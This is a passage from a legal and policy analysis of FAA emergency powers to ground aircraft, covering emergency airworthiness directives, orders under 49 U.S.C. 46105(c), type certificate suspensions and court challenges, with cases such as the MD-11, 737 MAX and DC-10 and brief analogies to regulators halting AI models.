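Agencies that claim good cause tend to do worse in court when nobody's safety is at stake. In *Mack Trucks*, the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) had issued a rule that let Navistar pay a penalty and keep selling diesel engines that did not meet a pollution standard. Navistar was running out of the emission credits it needed to sell them, and the EPA said there was no time for comments. Competitors that had spent money on meeting the standard sued. The D.C. Circuit struck down the rule because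 the only emergency was one company's commercial difficulty, which it had brought on itself.

The agency must also show that the public interest it cites is under threat. In *Sorenson Communications v. FCC* (2014), the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) said it had skipped public comment to save a fund that pays for captioned telephone calls for people with hearing loss. The D.C. Circuit agreed that a financial emergency might sometimes justify this, but found too little evidence that the fund was about to run out. It also held that it would not defer to the agency on whether the facts amounted to good cause.

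The MD-11 directive resembles the cases the FAA won. People had died, the cause was unknown, and other aircraft had the same structure. Its good-cause statement was thin, but a court could also consider the facts of the accident. A regulator that halted an AI model after a comparable accident would have a similarly strong argument. If it acted on a forecast of harm instead, it would have to show that the danger was too imminent to allow time for public comment. That could be difficult if its evidence was classified or consisted of a few tests that experts interpreted differently.

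### Did the FAA wait too long?

Courts are less sympathetic when an agency's own delay created the emergency. Congress had given the FAA a temporary power to impose fines, and the agency waited about nine months to issue the procedural rules, then argued that it had no time for comments. The D.C. Circuit rejected that argument in *Air Transport Association v. Department of Transportation* (1990). The judgment lost its force after the FAA replaced the rules, but the reasoning is hard to fault.

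A critic could apply it to the MD-11. In 2011 Boeing told operators that a bearing in the mount joining the rear of the pylon to the wing had failed four times on three aircraft. Boeing had concluded that a failure would not endanger the aircraft, and advised operators to look for the problem during routine inspections. After the UPS crash, investigators found that the same kind of bearing had cracked and split in two. Boeing had recommended a modified bearing but did not forbid airlines from installing the original design again, according to FlightGlobal's *Boeing flagged MD-11 pylon bearing concerns years before UPS crash*.

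If the FAA knew about the failures in 2011, it had 14 years to propose an inspection rule and take comments. How much it knew was still unclear in early 2026, when the NTSB was reviewing the FAA's correspondence with Boeing about the failures, according to Transport Topics.

Evidence that the FAA had ignored a warning would justify serious criticism of its work before the crash, but it would be a poor reason to strike down the grounding. Until November 2025, the manufacturer believed that a broken bearing did not threaten the aircraft. The crash gave the FAA strong reason to doubt that view, and the urgency dated from then. The harm from annulling a rule because it came late also depends on the kind of rule. If a court annuls procedural rules, the agency has to wait before it can collect fines, whereas annulling a grounding endangers crews and people living under the flight path, who had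 no part in the delay.

### Comments after the decision

The complaint that agencies overuse good cause is harder to dismiss. The FAA justified its two November 2025 directives in almost the same words, although one followed an MD-11 accident and the other covered more aircraft because their design was similar. Neither justification included an estimate of how likely another engine was to fall off or how much risk a delay would add. The same wording would suit almost any grounding, so it gives the public little basis for judging whether these two were necessary.

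Both directives invited the public to comment after they were issued, and the FAA said it would consider the comments and might amend the rule in response. This is better than nothing, and the speed of the extension to the DC-10 suggests that the FAA will revise a directive when it learns something new. But officials have less reason to listen to comments after they have grounded a fleet than while they are still deciding whether to do so.

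Another problem in the MD-11 case was that comments closed on 8 January 2026, months before the FAA approved Boeing's method in May. Commenters could discuss whether the aircraft should be grounded, but not whether the approved repair was good enough to let them fly. The FAA made that decision, the main safety decision remaining, without a public proposal.

The need for speed in November does not explain this. A week after a crash there may be no time for comments, but six months is enough time to publish a proposed remedy and hear from pilots, mechanics and other airlines. The FAA could reply that a further round of comments would have kept safe aircraft idle longer, at great expense to their owners. But the agency could have avoided much of that delay by taking comments while it reviewed Boeing's submission.

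Congress has set a deadline for replacing emergency rules in workplace safety. Under 29 U.S.C. 655(c), the Secretary of Labor can issue an emergency standard that takes effect on publication if workers face grave danger. The emergency standard also serves as the proposal for a permanent one, which the Secretary must issue within six months after completing the ordinary procedure. An emergency airworthiness directive has no such deadline and stays in force until the FAA changes it or a court sets it aside. If Congress gave an agency the power to halt AI models by emergency rule, it could impose the same six-month deadline without slowing the initial halt.

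## Emergency orders of prohibition under 49 U.S.C. 46105(c)

The FAA Administrator can issue an emergency order of prohibition when, in the Administrator's opinion, there is a safety emergency. Unlike an emergency AD, the order does not require an unsafe condition in a product or good cause for skipping public comment. The FAA has used this power to ground the Boeing 737 MAX in March 2019, to keep one man from flying at his own air show, and to cut airline schedules during a government shutdown.

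### What the statute requires

Section 46105(c), in the U.S. Code's *Regulations and orders*, lets the Administrator act when he "is of the opinion that an emergency exists" that relates to safety in air commerce and requires immediate action. Congress did not define an emergency or specify how much evidence he needs, but courts check that his opinion has some basis in fact.

The emergency must require immediate action and concern safety, so an airline's imminent bankruptcy would not count. The Administrator may then make regulations or issue orders, either on his own initiative or in response to a complaint.

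Section 46105(c) does not mention a certificate, a product or a defect. The FAA relied on this a year before it grounded the 737 MAX. On 11 March 2018, a helicopter flying with its doors off lost power near New York City, hit the East River and rolled over. All the passengers died. They had been wearing harnesses that let them sit in the doorway, and the operator had given them knives to cut themselves free in an emergency. Eleven days later, the FAA's *"Doors-off" and "Open-door" Flight Prohibition* (2018) banned harnesses that passengers could not release quickly on paid doors-off flights. It identified the emergency as the use of harnesses the FAA had never approved, not a fault in the helicopter.

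Under section 46105(c), the Administrator does not have to give notice or follow the procedural rules of the Administrative Procedure Act, so he does not need to claim good cause for skipping them. The section also lets him act "without regard to this part", which is more troublesome. "This part" is the main body of federal law on air commerce and safety, including section 46105 itself, so a literal reading would free emergency orders from many of the other limits Congress has placed on the FAA.

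The revision notes in the U.S. Code suggest a narrower meaning. Before 1994 the statute let the agency act without waiting for the affected parties to answer, holding a hearing or making a report. Congress substituted the present wording "to eliminate unnecessary words". It also dropped a requirement that emergency orders be "just and reasonable" and a phrase limiting them to what was essential for safety, treating both as unnecessary.

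If Congress meant only to tidy the language, someone challenging an order could argue that those limits still apply. The FAA would find this hard to dispute, because its *Emergency Order Establishing Operating Limitations on the Use of Navigable Airspace* (2025) relied on words that Congress had dropped from a different section in the same revision, on the ground that the changes were not meant to alter the law.

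The second sentence of section 46105(c) requires the Administrator to "begin a proceeding immediately" about the emergency and to give that proceeding preference when practicable. Congress evidently expected the ordinary process to follow an emergency order, but it set no deadline for finishing it. In the harness order, the FAA said it intended to start a rulemaking. It published the final rule, *Use of Supplemental Restraint Systems* (2024), more than six years later, while the emergency order was still in force.

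### The 737 MAX order

The FAA order of 13 March 2019 set out three findings of fact. Two described the crashes of Lion Air flight 610 in October 2018 and Ethiopian Airlines flight 302, which went down six minutes after leaving Addis Ababa on 10 March 2019, killing 157 people. The other was that the 737-8 and 737-9 shared nearly identical design features. Both aircraft that crashed were 737-8s, so the FAA needed this finding to justify grounding the 737-9 as well.

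The order relied on evidence that had emerged the same day from the wreckage and from more precise satellite data on the Ethiopian aircraft's flight path. The Acting Administrator concluded that the similarities with the Lion Air crash warranted investigating "the possibility of a shared cause", but he did not claim that the crashes shared one.

The order barred airlines with US certificates from flying the 737 MAX anywhere and barred everyone from flying it in US territory. The order did not stop foreign airlines from flying it outside US territory.

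Aircraft already in the air could continue to their "soonest planned landing" but could not take off again. Without this exception, every crew flying a 737 MAX at the time would have violated the order as soon as the FAA issued it. An agency that halted an AI model might need a similar rule for work in progress, if stopping it midway could itself cause harm.

The FAA could also still allow flights for the work that would end the grounding. It could issue special permits for flights without passengers, for example to take an aircraft to a maintenance base or to test one that Boeing had just built. It could also issue experimental certificates for aircraft used to certify design changes.

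### How the FAA lifted the order

The order lasted 20 months. During that time the FAA determined that the two crashes had a common cause and found an unsafe condition. In August 2020 it proposed an AD and invited comments. It approved Boeing's design changes on 17 November. The next day it issued the final directive, AD 2020-24-02, and rescinded the emergency order.

The FAA lifted the order separately for different groups of aircraft. It lifted the order immediately for aircraft that had not yet received their first FAA airworthiness certificates, because they would have to conform to the amended design. It also lifted the order immediately for foreign-registered aircraft. If a foreign authority did not require the amended design or something equally safe, the FAA planned to restrict that country's 737 MAXs under the Chicago Convention, the main treaty on international civil aviation.

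For the existing US fleet, the order remained in force until the Federal Register published the AD, so aircraft without the fix stayed grounded. The legal basis for the grounding changed from the Acting Administrator's opinion that there was an emergency to a finding of an unsafe condition, on which the public had been able to comment.

The FAA published its proposal nearly 17 months after the order, although the statute requires it to begin a proceeding "immediately". In the order, the FAA had committed only to begin one "as appropriate". The agency could not propose a remedy before Boeing had designed one, and its technical investigation may have counted as a proceeding, since the statute does not define the term. But if an investigation is enough, the duty to begin a proceeding puts little pressure on the agency to replace an emergency order with an ordinary rule.

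### Why an order and not a directive?

The FAA grounded the 737 MAX by emergency order and the MD-11 by emergency airworthiness directive, two instruments with different legal terms.

| | 737 MAX order, March 2019 | MD-11 emergency AD, November 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Trigger | The Acting Administrator's opinion that there was an emergency, based on similarities between two crashes | A finding that an unsafe condition was likely in other aircraft of the same type design |
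| Addressee | US-certificated operators everywhere, and anyone flying the aircraft in US territory | Known owners and operators of US aircraft; everyone else subject to the AD after publication |
| Procedure | No prior notice, comment period or finding of good cause | Comments after issue, with good cause for not taking them earlier |
| Duration | Until the FAA rescinded it, after 20 months | Until the FAA changes it, though aircraft could fly again after six months |
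| Exit | The FAA had to lift the order | Each operator could return an aircraft to service after an approved inspection and any necessary repairs |

For an airline, how a grounding ends matters most. Under the MD-11 directive, an airline could return its own aircraft to service by doing the approved work. An airline with a 737 MAX had to wait for the FAA to lift the order, even if it was ready to make the repairs.

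The FAA did not explain in the order why it chose this instrument. The most convincing explanation is that it wanted to stop foreign airlines from flying the aircraft in the United States. The emergency order covered both US- and foreign-registered aircraft, whereas AD 2020-24-02 covered only US-registered aircraft and the FAA had to rely on the Chicago Convention for the others.

Uncertainty about the cause may also have played a part. In the order, the FAA cited only a possible shared cause, and it says it identified the unsafe condition afterwards. But the agency had already found an unsafe condition in the 737 MAX in November 2018, when it ordered changes to the flight manual, and it later grounded the MD-11 without knowing why the engine had come off. So it could probably have drafted an emergency AD in March 2019.

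Another possible reason is that the FAA had no corrective work to prescribe. In 2025 it got round this by requiring a method it had not yet approved. Speed explains little, because the FAA issued its emergency AD on the 737-9 in 2024 only a day after the panel blew out.

### One pilot and one flight school

Don Ickes owned a 38-acre airfield in Osterburg, Pennsylvania, where he flew a two-seat Challenger II. He maintained that it was an ultralight. Ultralights are very light single-seat aircraft that require no registration, airworthiness certificate or pilot certificate. The FAA disagreed. It had fined him $3,000 in 1992, later revoked his student pilot certificate after finding that he flew dangerously, and fined him $28,000 in January 2001.

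Ickes then advertised on the internet a weekend of flying demonstrations, with horse riding and a candy drop for children. On 28 June 2001, the day before it was due to start, the FAA ordered him to stop flying the Challenger or any other aircraft until he had the necessary certificates and an inspection.

In *Don R. Ickes v. Federal Aviation Administration* (2002), Ickes argued that there was no emergency because his dispute with the FAA had built up over a year or two and was mostly not about safety. The Third Circuit upheld the order. Following earlier decisions in two other circuits, it asked only whether the finding of an emergency was a "clear error of judgment" without any rational basis in fact. The FAA knew the dates on which Ickes planned to fly an uninspected aircraft in front of the public and had little time to stop him.

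Ickes also claimed that Congress could not regulate recreational flying within one state. The Third Circuit replied that Congress may regulate the use of navigable airspace and protect aircraft from local threats. A low-level airway ran just north of Osterburg, and two airports with commercial traffic were within several miles.

Ickes had no valid pilot or airworthiness certificate, so the FAA could not have stopped him by suspending one. An AI regulator would likewise have no licence to suspend if a developer had never needed one. But the court relied heavily on Ickes' history of breaking certification rules. Where no such rules existed, a regulator would have to show the danger in some other way.

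The emergency was less obvious in the D.C. Circuit's *Warbird Adventures, Inc. and Thom Richard v. Federal Aviation Administration* (2021). Warbird sold flying lessons in a P-40N, a Second World War fighter whose certification did not allow it to carry people for payment. In July 2020 the FAA issued an emergency order to stop the lessons, and the company asked the court for an emergency stay, according to AIN (2020).

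The D.C. Circuit upheld the order. Warbird had continued the lessons after inspectors told it they were unlawful, kept advertising them after a formal letter, and refused to rule them out in future. The court said that these reasons together amounted to substantial evidence of an emergency, though perhaps none would have been enough alone. All three concern the company's defiance, and the court identified no particular danger in teaching people to fly the P-40N. The judgment is unpublished, which limits its value as precedent, but it suggests that the FAA can treat persistent disregard of a safety rule as an emergency without pointing to an accident.

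### The flight cuts of November 2025

In November 2025 the FAA used section 46105(c) to address a danger that came from the government's own operations. Air traffic controllers had been working without pay since 3 October because Congress had not passed a budget. The FAA ordered airlines to cut their daytime and evening domestic flights at 40 busy airports by 4 per cent on 7 November, rising to 10 per cent a week later. From 10 November it allowed commercial space launches and re-entries only at night. *FAA Issues Emergency Order Restricting Air Carrier Operations at 40 Airports* (2025), from the airport executives' association AAAE, described the order as unprecedented.

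The FAA cited voluntary safety reports from October and signs of stress at the 40 airports. It said existing measures had managed the risk, but that unpredictable staffing was causing fatigue and adding to the risk. When the FAA announced the cuts, Transportation Secretary Sean Duffy said, "It's safe to fly today." Unlike the 737 MAX order, the document contained no express finding that an emergency existed.

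The FAA could reasonably use an emergency power even while telling the public that flying was safe, because preventing a collision is a reasonable way to "meet" an emergency. Waiting for tired controllers to cause one would have been foolish. It is less clear whether section 46105(c) would have been enough by itself. The order also cited section 40103, which gives the FAA broad control over the use of airspace, so it doesn't clearly establish the limits of the emergency power.

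The order does show that the FAA can use this power to reduce an activity without stopping it, and adjust the limits as conditions change. On 12 November the FAA issued a *Cancellation and Replacement of Emergency Order Establishing Operating Limitations* (2025), which set the cut at 6 per cent and barred private and charter flights from 12 airports, with some exceptions. The FAA also allowed itself to change the percentage by posting a notice on its website, and used the *November 14 Addendum* (2025) to lower the cut to 3 per cent. By then controllers were returning to work in normal numbers, and the *Cancellation of Emergency Order Establishing Operating Limitations* (2025) ended the restrictions on 17 November, ten days after they began.

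### Challenging an order in court

Section 46110, *Judicial review*, gives anyone with a "substantial interest" in an FAA order 60 days to petition a federal court of appeals. Petitioners may choose the D.C. Circuit or the circuit where they live or have their main place of business. The court can change the order or set it aside, in whole or in part, and only the Supreme Court can review its decision.

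Challengers do not have to be airlines or manufacturers. In March 2026, Robert Levine used this route to challenge a temporary flight restriction (Reporters Committee for Freedom of the Press, *Petition for Review of an Order of the Federal Aviation Administration*, 2026).

The court will normally consider only objections that someone raised during the FAA's proceeding. It can make an exception if there was a reasonable ground for not raising them, and a person bound by an order issued without notice would seem to have such a ground.

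Filing a petition does not suspend the order. The court can grant a stay for good cause, after giving the FAA reasonable notice, and a stay may be the only remedy that comes in time. The courts took eight months to decide *Warbird* and 13 months to decide *Ickes*. An airline that objected to the November 2025 cuts had 60 days to file a petition, but the cuts lasted only ten days.

A court may also dismiss a case as moot once the emergency is over. The Eighth Circuit did so in *Excalibur Aviation, Inc. v. Federal Aviation Administration*, where the FAA had declared an emergency to revoke a certificate at once. The NTSB has 60 days to decide such an appeal, and the court thought this gave the holder ample time to ask for a stay. Excalibur had waited more than a month before challenging the emergency. In *Armstrong v. FAA*, Judge Ginsburg likewise dismissed a private pilot's petition as moot.

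Those cases concerned certificates, not orders under section 46105(c). Their reasoning fits a ten-day order less well because a company is less likely to obtain a stay before such a short order expires. A court might therefore be more willing to rule on a short order after it has expired, if the FAA is likely to impose another on the same company.

### An opinion backed by facts

Section 46105(b) requires the FAA to include in an order "the findings of fact on which the order is based" and to serve the order on the people affected. This provides a check on emergency orders under section 46105(c), where the usual worry is that one official's opinion can stop an industry. The people affected can see what they have to dispute, and a court can compare the stated facts with the evidence.

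However, section 46105(b) is in the same part of the law that the Administrator may disregard in an emergency, so the FAA could argue that it does not have to state any findings. This argument is weak because the older wording excused the agency from hearings and reports but did not mention findings of fact. The FAA also stated findings in both the harness order and the 737 MAX order. In November 2025 it described its evidence more loosely, without giving figures for controller absences, fatigue or safety reports.

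Even when the FAA states its findings, the courts defer heavily to its judgement. That is reasonable for an emergency power, because the agency often has to decide before it has good evidence. A mistaken grounding costs airlines a great deal of money, but hundreds of people can die if the agency wrongly waits.

The 737 MAX case also suggests that officials can be too slow to use this power. According to FLYING, the Transportation Department's inspector general found that FAA engineers had noticed similarities between the crashes, estimated a high risk of another and urged an immediate grounding. Senior officials chose to wait for more detailed flight data, although section 46105(c) did not require them to. The FAA became the last aviation authority in the world to ground the aircraft. HSToday reported that the inspector general considered the FAA's steps consistent with its procedures, which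 deliberately leave much to engineers' judgement.

The duty to state findings applies only when the FAA issues an order, so it does not address this kind of delay. It is still worth having, and Congress could remove the doubt by stating that section 46105(b) applies in emergencies. A law giving an agency the same power over AI models should include that duty from the start, because a developer that did not know the facts behind a halt would struggle to challenge it in court or work out what to fix.

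## Suspending, amending or revoking a type certificate

The holder of a suspended type certificate can appeal to the NTSB, which reviews the facts more fully than a court does when a company challenges an emergency order. The best-known suspension is the DC-10's, which the FAA imposed for 37 days in 1979.

### What section 44709 requires

Section 44709 of Title 49 of the U.S. Code allows the FAA Administrator to reinspect an aircraft, engine, propeller or appliance at any time. Since 2003 the power has also covered design organisations and production certificate holders. After a reinspection or any other investigation, the Administrator may amend, suspend or revoke any part of a certificate on deciding that safety and the public interest require it.

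An amendment might lower an aircraft's maximum takeoff weight and leave the rest of the approval unchanged. A revocation, unlike a suspension, is permanent, and the manufacturer would have to apply for a new certificate.

The Administrator must investigate before suspending, amending or revoking a type certificate, but Congress did not say how thoroughly. The Administrator does not have to show that the holder broke a rule, or that the product has an unsafe condition that other units probably share.

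Before acting, the FAA Administrator must tell the holder the charges or other reasons for the proposed action. He must normally also let the holder answer them and argue against the action. In an emergency he can act without hearing from the holder, but he must still give his reasons.

A person "adversely affected" by the order can appeal to the NTSB. Before 1994, only a person whose certificate the order affected could appeal. The current wording seems broad enough to let an airline appeal the suspension of a manufacturer's certificate, though according to the revision notes Congress changed the words only for consistency.

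The Board can change or reverse the order if it finds that safety and the public interest do not require the order. It can also replace a suspension with a fine. Until Congress removed the requirement in 2012, the Board had to follow the FAA's interpretations of the law and its published policy on penalties, unless they were arbitrary or unlawful. The Administrator can appeal a ruling against the FAA to a federal court of appeals only if he decides that it will seriously hamper the agency's work.

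The timetable depends on whether the Administrator declares an emergency. In the text of September 2024, the steps are:

| | Ordinary order | Emergency order |
|---|---|---|
| Before the order | The FAA gives its reasons and hears the holder's answer | The FAA gives its reasons |
| During an appeal | The order has no effect | The order stays in force |
| Challenge to the emergency itself | None needed | The holder has 48 hours from receiving the order to ask for a review, and the Board has five days to rule |
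| If the Board finds no emergency | Does not arise | The order has no effect while the appeal continues |
| Decision on the appeal | Within 60 days of filing | Within 60 days of filing |

A manufacturer facing an ordinary suspension can keep its certificate until the Board rules, so the FAA would probably declare an emergency if it used a suspension to ground a dangerous aircraft.

### The Chicago crash and three rounds of inspections

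On 25 May 1979 the left engine and its pylon tore away from American Airlines flight 191, a DC-10 bound for Los Angeles, as it was raising its nose for takeoff at Chicago's O'Hare airport. They took about three feet of the wing's front edge with them. The aircraft climbed to about 325 feet, rolled left until its wings were past vertical, and crashed 31 seconds after leaving the ground. All 271 people on board and two on the ground died, according to the NTSB's *Aircraft Accident Report* (1979).

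The engine's separation caused the outer slats on the left wing to retract without any command from the crew. Slats are panels on the front edge of a wing that extend to give it more lift at low speed. With the outer slats retracted, the left wing stalled while the right wing kept flying. The crew had also lost the systems that would have warned them of the stall and of the mismatch between the slats.

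Two days later the NTSB's *Safety Recommendation(s) A-79-41* (1979) reported a fatigue fracture in the pylon. The Board asked the FAA for an emergency directive requiring airlines to inspect the pylon attachments on every DC-10. The FAA's western regional office issued one by telegram on 28 May. Mechanics had to look for cracks in a flange at the rear of each wing pylon, and inspect or replace certain bolts. On 29 May the FAA added inspections of the structure joining the pylon to the wing.

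Soon after the DC-10s returned to service, investigators began to suspect the way airlines maintained them. McDonnell Douglas's manuals told mechanics to remove the engine from the pylon before removing the pylon from the wing. Some airlines saved time by lowering the two together on a forklift. Time's *Debacle of the DC-10* explained that the job allowed an error of only a sixteenth of an inch and that a knock could damage vital parts. American Airlines replied that two McDonnell Douglas representatives had watched it change its first pylon in 1977, and that the manufacturer had never objected to the one-step method.

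The NTSB telephoned the FAA about the problem on 2 June and confirmed its advice two days later in *Safety Recommendation(s) A-79-45 and -46* (1979). On 4 June the FAA amended its directive again, requiring another inspection of certain DC-10s from which mechanics had removed the engine and pylon.

The FAA based that third directive on the assumption that the danger lay mainly in aircraft that mechanics had mishandled. American's mechanics then found hairline cracks in two DC-10s that had already passed inspection. Time reported that nobody had used a fork-lift on either aircraft. If inspectors had cleared cracked aircraft, and fork-lifts did not explain the cracks, the FAA could no longer say which DC-10s were safe.

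### The passengers' lawsuit

By then the Airline Passengers Association, a Texas company that sold flight insurance and baggage tags, had also filed two lawsuits in Washington to make the FAA ground every DC-10 until the agency had solved the aircraft's problems. Appealing to the NTSB would not have helped passengers, because they were complaining that the FAA had not issued an order, which left them nothing to appeal against.

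One judge deferred to the FAA, but the other, Aubrey Robinson, ordered a grounding. He said passengers could suffer "irreparable damage", whereas "all the airlines lose is money". The FAA asked for a chance to show that it had acted prudently, and he postponed his order until a hearing the next day.

FAA Administrator Langhorne Bond was in London, on his way to the Paris Air Show, when he heard about the new cracks. His lawyers reached him later with news of the judge's order. He flew back by Concorde and announced that he was grounding the DC-10. According to Time, he said the cracks had changed his view from a "high likelihood of no risk" to "a sufficient likelihood of risk".

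### An aircraft that "may not" meet the standards

The FAA's regional director handed the order to the president of McDonnell Douglas in his Los Angeles office at 3:48 in the morning. Time reported that the company called it "extreme and unwarranted" and objected that the order covered later versions of the aircraft on which no defects had shown up.

The order of 6 June, which the NTSB reprinted in large part, gave two reasons for doubting the design. Inspections kept finding cracks in pylon mountings, and an FAA audit of the original certification data had produced preliminary findings that the pylon assembly might not comply with 14 CFR 25.571, the rule on metal fatigue. For any structure whose failure could destroy the aircraft, that rule required the manufacturer to show either that the structure would withstand the repeated loads of normal service or that, if one main element broke,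 the rest would still carry specified loads.

Bond wrote that he had "reason to believe" the DC-10 might not meet the requirements for a type certificate, but he did not claim that the pylon had failed this test. He concluded that safety and the public interest required suspending the certificate until the FAA could establish that the aircraft met the requirements. He also declared an emergency, citing both the power to suspend certificates and the separate emergency power that is now section 46105(c).

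A type certificate records a finding that the design is safe, and the FAA no longer had good grounds for that finding. This supported withdrawing the approval, although McDonnell Douglas could fairly object that doubt is a weak basis for doing so, since almost any serious crash will make someone doubt the design. The better of Bond's two reasons was the cracks in aircraft that had passed inspection, because they meant that the obvious milder remedy, more inspections, had already failed.

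### Judge Fowler's ruling

On 7 June the FAA opened two investigations, one into how US airlines maintained their DC-10s and the other into McDonnell Douglas and the certification of the pylon, including whether the FAA's own rules and practices were good enough. More than 100 FAA investigators worked with the manufacturer, according to Time. Bond received three reports between 25 June and 9 July.

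Airlines asked the NTSB to lift the suspension, and about five weeks into the grounding, William Fowler, an administrative law judge at the Board, ruled in their favour. *Blow to DC10 hopes* (Bloxham, 1979) reported that Fowler would end the grounding in 48 hours unless the FAA successfully appealed. The article, in a New Zealand newspaper, mistakenly described him as a US Supreme Court judge.

An FAA lawyer, Jonathan Howe, said the agency would appeal to the full Board. He added that the DC-10s would stay on the ground in any case, because a separate order barred them from taking off or landing in the United States. He was probably referring to a special regulation the FAA had issued on the day of the suspension, which Robb (1981), in *British Caledonian Airways Limited v. Bond*, described as a ban on operating any DC-10. (The D.C. Circuit held in that case that the FAA had no authority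 to apply the ban to foreign aircraft, according to The Christian Science Monitor's *Court says FAA exceeded authority in DC-10 ban*.)

If Howe was right, the airlines could have won their appeal and still been unable to fly, because the NTSB could restore the certificate but could not lift the FAA's separate ban on the flights. A right of appeal protects much less if the agency can get the same result by another means that the appeal does not cover.

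### How the FAA restored the certificate

The FAA lifted the suspension on 13 July. Bond found that the DC-10 met the certification standards "with respect to those matters investigated", taking into account the action the FAA had taken as a result, according to the NTSB. The FAA attached a good deal of work to the aircraft's return by issuing several airworthiness directives the same day:

- Before the next flight, airlines had to alter the stall warning system so that it used information from both wings.
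- They had to inspect the slat mechanism before the next flight, unless they had done so since 6 June, and then at least every 600 flight hours.
- They had to inspect the pylons and repeat different parts of the inspection at intervals of between 100 and 3,000 hours. A hard landing or severe turbulence also called for an inspection.
- An aircraft became unairworthy if mechanics installed the engine and pylon as a single unit, so the fork-lift method was finished.

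On 30 July the FAA proposed a further change through ordinary notice and comment. Airlines would have 1,500 flight hours to fit a second stall warning computer and a device to shake the first officer's control column as well as the captain's.

The FAA found that the DC-10 met its standards on the same day that it forbade anyone to fly the aircraft without altering it. The NTSB's final report, in December, helps to explain why it could do both. When the FAA certified the DC-10, nobody had considered what would happen if a pylon came off and made several other systems fail. The design could therefore comply with the standards and still be vulnerable to the accident that destroyed flight 191. The Board blamed the crash mainly on improper maintenance, but it listed the vulnerability of the pylon attachments and of the slat system among the contributing causes.

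Bond was right to stop the flights, but his order allowed the DC-10 to return once it met the certification criteria, which did not cover the whole danger. The FAA could have met the order's terms by restoring the certificate and leaving the stall warning system as it was. It needed directives to get the aircraft changed.

### What suspension adds to a grounding

A suspension casts doubt on every aircraft built to the design, including those with no sign of damage, because it puts the design's approval in question. Owners can often satisfy a directive by repairing their own aircraft, but repairs do not end a suspension, so they have to wait until the FAA is satisfied with the design.

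Operators and regulators outside the United States also followed the FAA, bringing the number of grounded DC-10s from 138 to about 274, according to The Air Current's *Searching for 40-year-old lessons for Boeing in the grounding of the DC-10*. Air New Zealand lost a net $7.5 million, The Press' *DC 10 ban may be lifted today* (1979) reported. The airline paid $300,000 to use a Pan American 747 for six return flights, and the DC-8s it put on the route carried 140 passengers instead of 246. McDonnell Douglas had still not recovered a year after the DC-10 returned to service, The Air Current wrote.

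The FAA did not suspend a type certificate when it grounded the 787, the 737 MAX, the 737-9 or the MD-11. This may be partly because directives became the more useful tool. In 2024 a directive let the FAA ground only the 737-9s with a particular panel and specify how each could return to service. Section 44709 allows the FAA to suspend part of a certificate, but suspension is a clumsy way to deal with a problem in one panel or battery.

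The manufacturer's right of appeal is another likely reason. If the FAA had suspended the 737 MAX's certificate in March 2019, Boeing could have appealed at once and had a decision by mid-May, more than a year before the FAA was ready to propose a remedy. The FAA would have had to defend its facts before a Board that could reject them. The Board would also have been in an awkward position, because it may have to rule on a grounding while investigating the crash that led to it, as it did in 1979.

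These reasons make sense for the FAA, but choosing a directive or an emergency order deprives the manufacturer of the only appeal in which someone outside the agency would find the facts within 60 days. That hardly matters if a grounding lasts a week, but the 737 MAX's lasted 20 months. For groundings that long, Congress could reasonably give manufacturers the same appeal whichever instrument the FAA uses.

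Suspension is still useful when the FAA has lost confidence in a whole design and cannot identify the part that needs fixing. In 1979, according to Time, the Air Line Pilots Association wanted the agency to re-examine the entire DC-10. An airworthiness directive about the pylons would not have met that demand.

A regulator that licensed AI models could use suspension in the same way if it had already written down the criteria a model must meet to get a licence. The FAA restored the DC-10's certificate when it found that the aircraft met criteria set before the crash. Without such criteria, the developer of a suspended model would have to meet whatever conditions the regulator chose afterwards.

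### Why Congress added a review of the emergency

Until 2000 the FAA could make a suspension or revocation take effect immediately by advising the NTSB that an emergency existed. The holder could appeal the order, and the NTSB had 60 days to decide, but the statute gave the holder no way to ask the NTSB to review whether there was an emergency.

Congress changed this because of what happened to Bob Hoover, an air show pilot. FAA inspectors watched him perform in Oklahoma City in 1992, and two months later they reported that he had flown badly and looked "frail". Independent doctors and a psychiatrist appointed by the FAA found him fit, but the agency grounded him in April 1993. It later returned his medical certificate, then immediately revoked it that December. AVweb's *The “Hoover Dam”*, an article on the law that followed, tells the story.

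Senator James Inhofe, who sponsored the change, said Hoover's experience was one of many. He described an airline captain whose certificates the FAA had revoked on an emergency basis in 1996, partly over records the captain had allegedly falsified in 1979. Inhofe asked how something so old could be an emergency. Pilots' unions and airline associations backed his proposal, and in April 2000 Congress gave certificate holders the right to the five-day review.

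The NTSB made the review narrow. Under the rules it adopted that July, its chief administrative law judge decided each petition, and the holder could not appeal to the full Board. The judge held no hearing and had to accept all the FAA's factual allegations as true. He asked only whether, on those facts, the Administrator had abused her discretion in declaring an emergency.

Holders filed 24 petitions by the end of October 2000, and all failed. Six had procedural faults, such as missing the 48-hour deadline. Chief judge William Fowler, who had ruled against the FAA over the DC-10, rejected the other 18 on their merits.

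The FAA accused one petitioner, a pilot named Esser, of making 13 commercial flights in January 1999 after his medical certificate had expired. It issued an emergency order revoking his licence about 17 months later, when he again had a valid certificate. Fowler conceded that the argument that this delay showed there was no emergency looked compelling "at first blush". But he held that an emergency could also be a serious situation, whether or not it was urgent.

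Another came from Baird, a flight dispatcher at Continental Airlines whose college records did not show that she had completed enough training. She sent the FAA certified details of the training, heard nothing for five months, and then received an emergency suspension. Fowler called the agency's silence "quite dismaying" but upheld the order, because he had to accept the FAA's claim that she could not prove her qualifications. When AVweb asked him what could ever justify a stay, he said it would be "hard to think of any" circumstances.

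### Acting first and holding the hearing later

The Fifth Amendment forbids the federal government from taking a person's property without due process of law, which usually means a hearing beforehand. In *Mathews v. Eldridge* (1976), however, the Supreme Court allowed the government to stop a man's disability benefits before holding a full hearing. The Court weighed what he stood to lose, the risk of a mistake, how much an earlier hearing would reduce that risk, and the government's interest, including the cost of the extra procedure.

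Under this test, the DC-10 suspension was easy to justify. The airlines and the manufacturer stood to lose a lot of money, and the chance of a mistake was high, as the words "may not" indicated. But a hearing in early June would have done little to reduce that chance, because nobody yet knew enough to settle the question and the FAA's investigators needed another month to report. During any hearing, passengers would have been flying on aircraft that might have had cracked pylons. Judge Robinson made much the same comparison when he weighed the passengers' lives against the airlines' money.

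His comparison is less persuasive when the financial loss is permanent. Section 44709 provides no compensation to a holder who wins the appeal. A large manufacturer can survive 60 days without a certificate, but a pilot may lose his income and a small company may fail. The later hearing is supposed to make up for the lack of an earlier one, but it can't do that for someone who has already gone out of business.

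The five-day review could have answered this objection, at least in part. But as the NTSB first ran it, the review did not test the facts, so the certificate holder still had to wait up to 60 days for anyone to examine the evidence. It would not have helped McDonnell Douglas in 1979. The judge would have had to assume that the inspections had found cracks and that the pylon might not comply, and then decide whether Bond had been unreasonable to call this an emergency.

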